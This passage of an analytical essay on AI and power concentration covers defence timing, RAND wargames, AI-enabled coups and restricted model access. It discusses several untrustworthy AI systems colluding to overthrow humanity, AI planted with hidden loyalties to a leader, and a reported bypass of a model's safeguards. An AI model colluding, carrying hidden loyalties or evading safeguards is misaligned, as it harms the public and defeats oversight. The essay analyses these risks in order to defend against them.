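The best reply to Buterin is that defences take time and money, and people may not spend either until they are in danger. This could give an attacker an advantage even without a merger or superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, made the point in the same discussion. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster.

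Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, reach a similar conclusion from inside the American nuclear weapons laboratories. They describe a "deep reluctance to spend precious resources on pre-emptive protections" for threats that may never appear. Their examples of slow defence planning include a new class of missile submarine, the first of which has been under construction since 2020 and which the navy expects to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Recent American cuts to vaccine and antiviral programmes are a more direct example of the reluctance to spend on protection, since those programmes would help against natural diseases too.

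Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, agreed with Buterin about timing. He argued that if an attacker needs years to build factories and robots, a defender whose AI is six months behind should have enough time. He is right about a defender who has already started work. Suppose filters and sensors take three years to install. A country that starts now with six-month-old AI finishes in three years, while one that waits two years and then uses the best AI available must work three times as fast to finish at the same time. For most physical defences, starting early probably matters more than having the best model.

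More rivals would not help if their AI systems worked together. Lukas Finnveden, also of Forethought, suggested that several untrustworthy systems might jointly overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could do better by informing on the others for a reward, and that humans could offer this deal through laws and courts they already respect. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer enough, and nobody has evidence on either point.

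Governments would have to act without knowing how long a lead would last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six RAND exercises in which participants advised a president. In the scenario, China was starting a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, and an American company later claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if these meant bypassing normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up part of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

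### Combining the leads at home

A president or company chief might use the same combination of abilities against their own country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders and civil servants to carry out their policies. A coup fails if enough of these people refuse, but AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

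Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the announcement of the same work, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the biggest AI projects as the likeliest plotters, and warns that established democracies are at risk too. It describes three ways in which AI could help them:

- An institution could replace its staff with AI that is loyal only to the person in charge.
- Someone could give an AI system a hidden loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the system was running weapons or government offices.
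- A few people could be the only ones with access to superhuman help in planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons development.

Rapid catch-up by China or an open-weight developer offers little protection against a coup. The plotters' rivals are judges, legislators and other officers, and a judge with no comparable AI is no better off because a foreign company is only four months behind the plotters. A coup also takes days rather than years once the preparations are complete. Of all the ways to turn an AI lead into control over other people, a coup seems the least likely to fail because a competitor catches up.

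It does depend on preparations that other people can see. While an army's vehicles and weapons still need human crews, those crews can refuse an illegal order. Replacing them would take years of purchases and budgets, which would give a legislature time to set conditions. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying the most important ones from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would leave two thirds of the systems unaffected. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their most advanced systems with several groups, so that no small circle has exclusive use.

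A successful coup would give its leaders control of one country. To gain a decisive advantage in the full sense, they would still have to overcome other states, including nuclear powers, probably with an economy and armed forces that had just been through a coup.

### Restricted access

When developers restrict access to a model to protect the public, they also decide who holds the strongest tools. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy institute, argues that limits on models such as Claude Mythos Preview concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget while it tightened control over models.

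Events that month gave the argument some support. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. The safeguards covered hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic told users when it downgraded their requests, except for requests that looked like distillation. After researchers protested, it apologised and made that safeguard visible too. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it withdrew both models from everyone.

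The distillation safeguard differs from the others, such as refusing to help with a weapon, because it protects the public less directly and also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. It may slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't easily tell which purpose mattered more. The White House order showed foreign users that they could lose access within a day. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access were encouraging people to adopt Chinese open models, which weakens both the restriction and the American lead.

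Stimson concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind. Stimson expected an open model with the same abilities within a year, and Anthropic says one arrived in under six months.

How much a restriction protects people depends on the domain. Software defenders need the same tools as attackers to find flaws first, so denying them access for long does real harm. In biology, few defenders need a model's help with the most dangerous work, and a single misuse could kill a great many people, so lasting limits are easier to justify. In persuasion, limits on the best model would achieve little, because free models can already persuade almost as well.

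A developer can also keep dangerous abilities from the general public without reserving them for itself. It can let auditors, courts, several government departments and allied countries use a model on the developer's servers, without giving any of them a copy that could be stolen. This would reduce the risk of a coup far more than it would increase the risk of misuse, provided the developer could not quietly cut off or weaken access for anyone investigating it.
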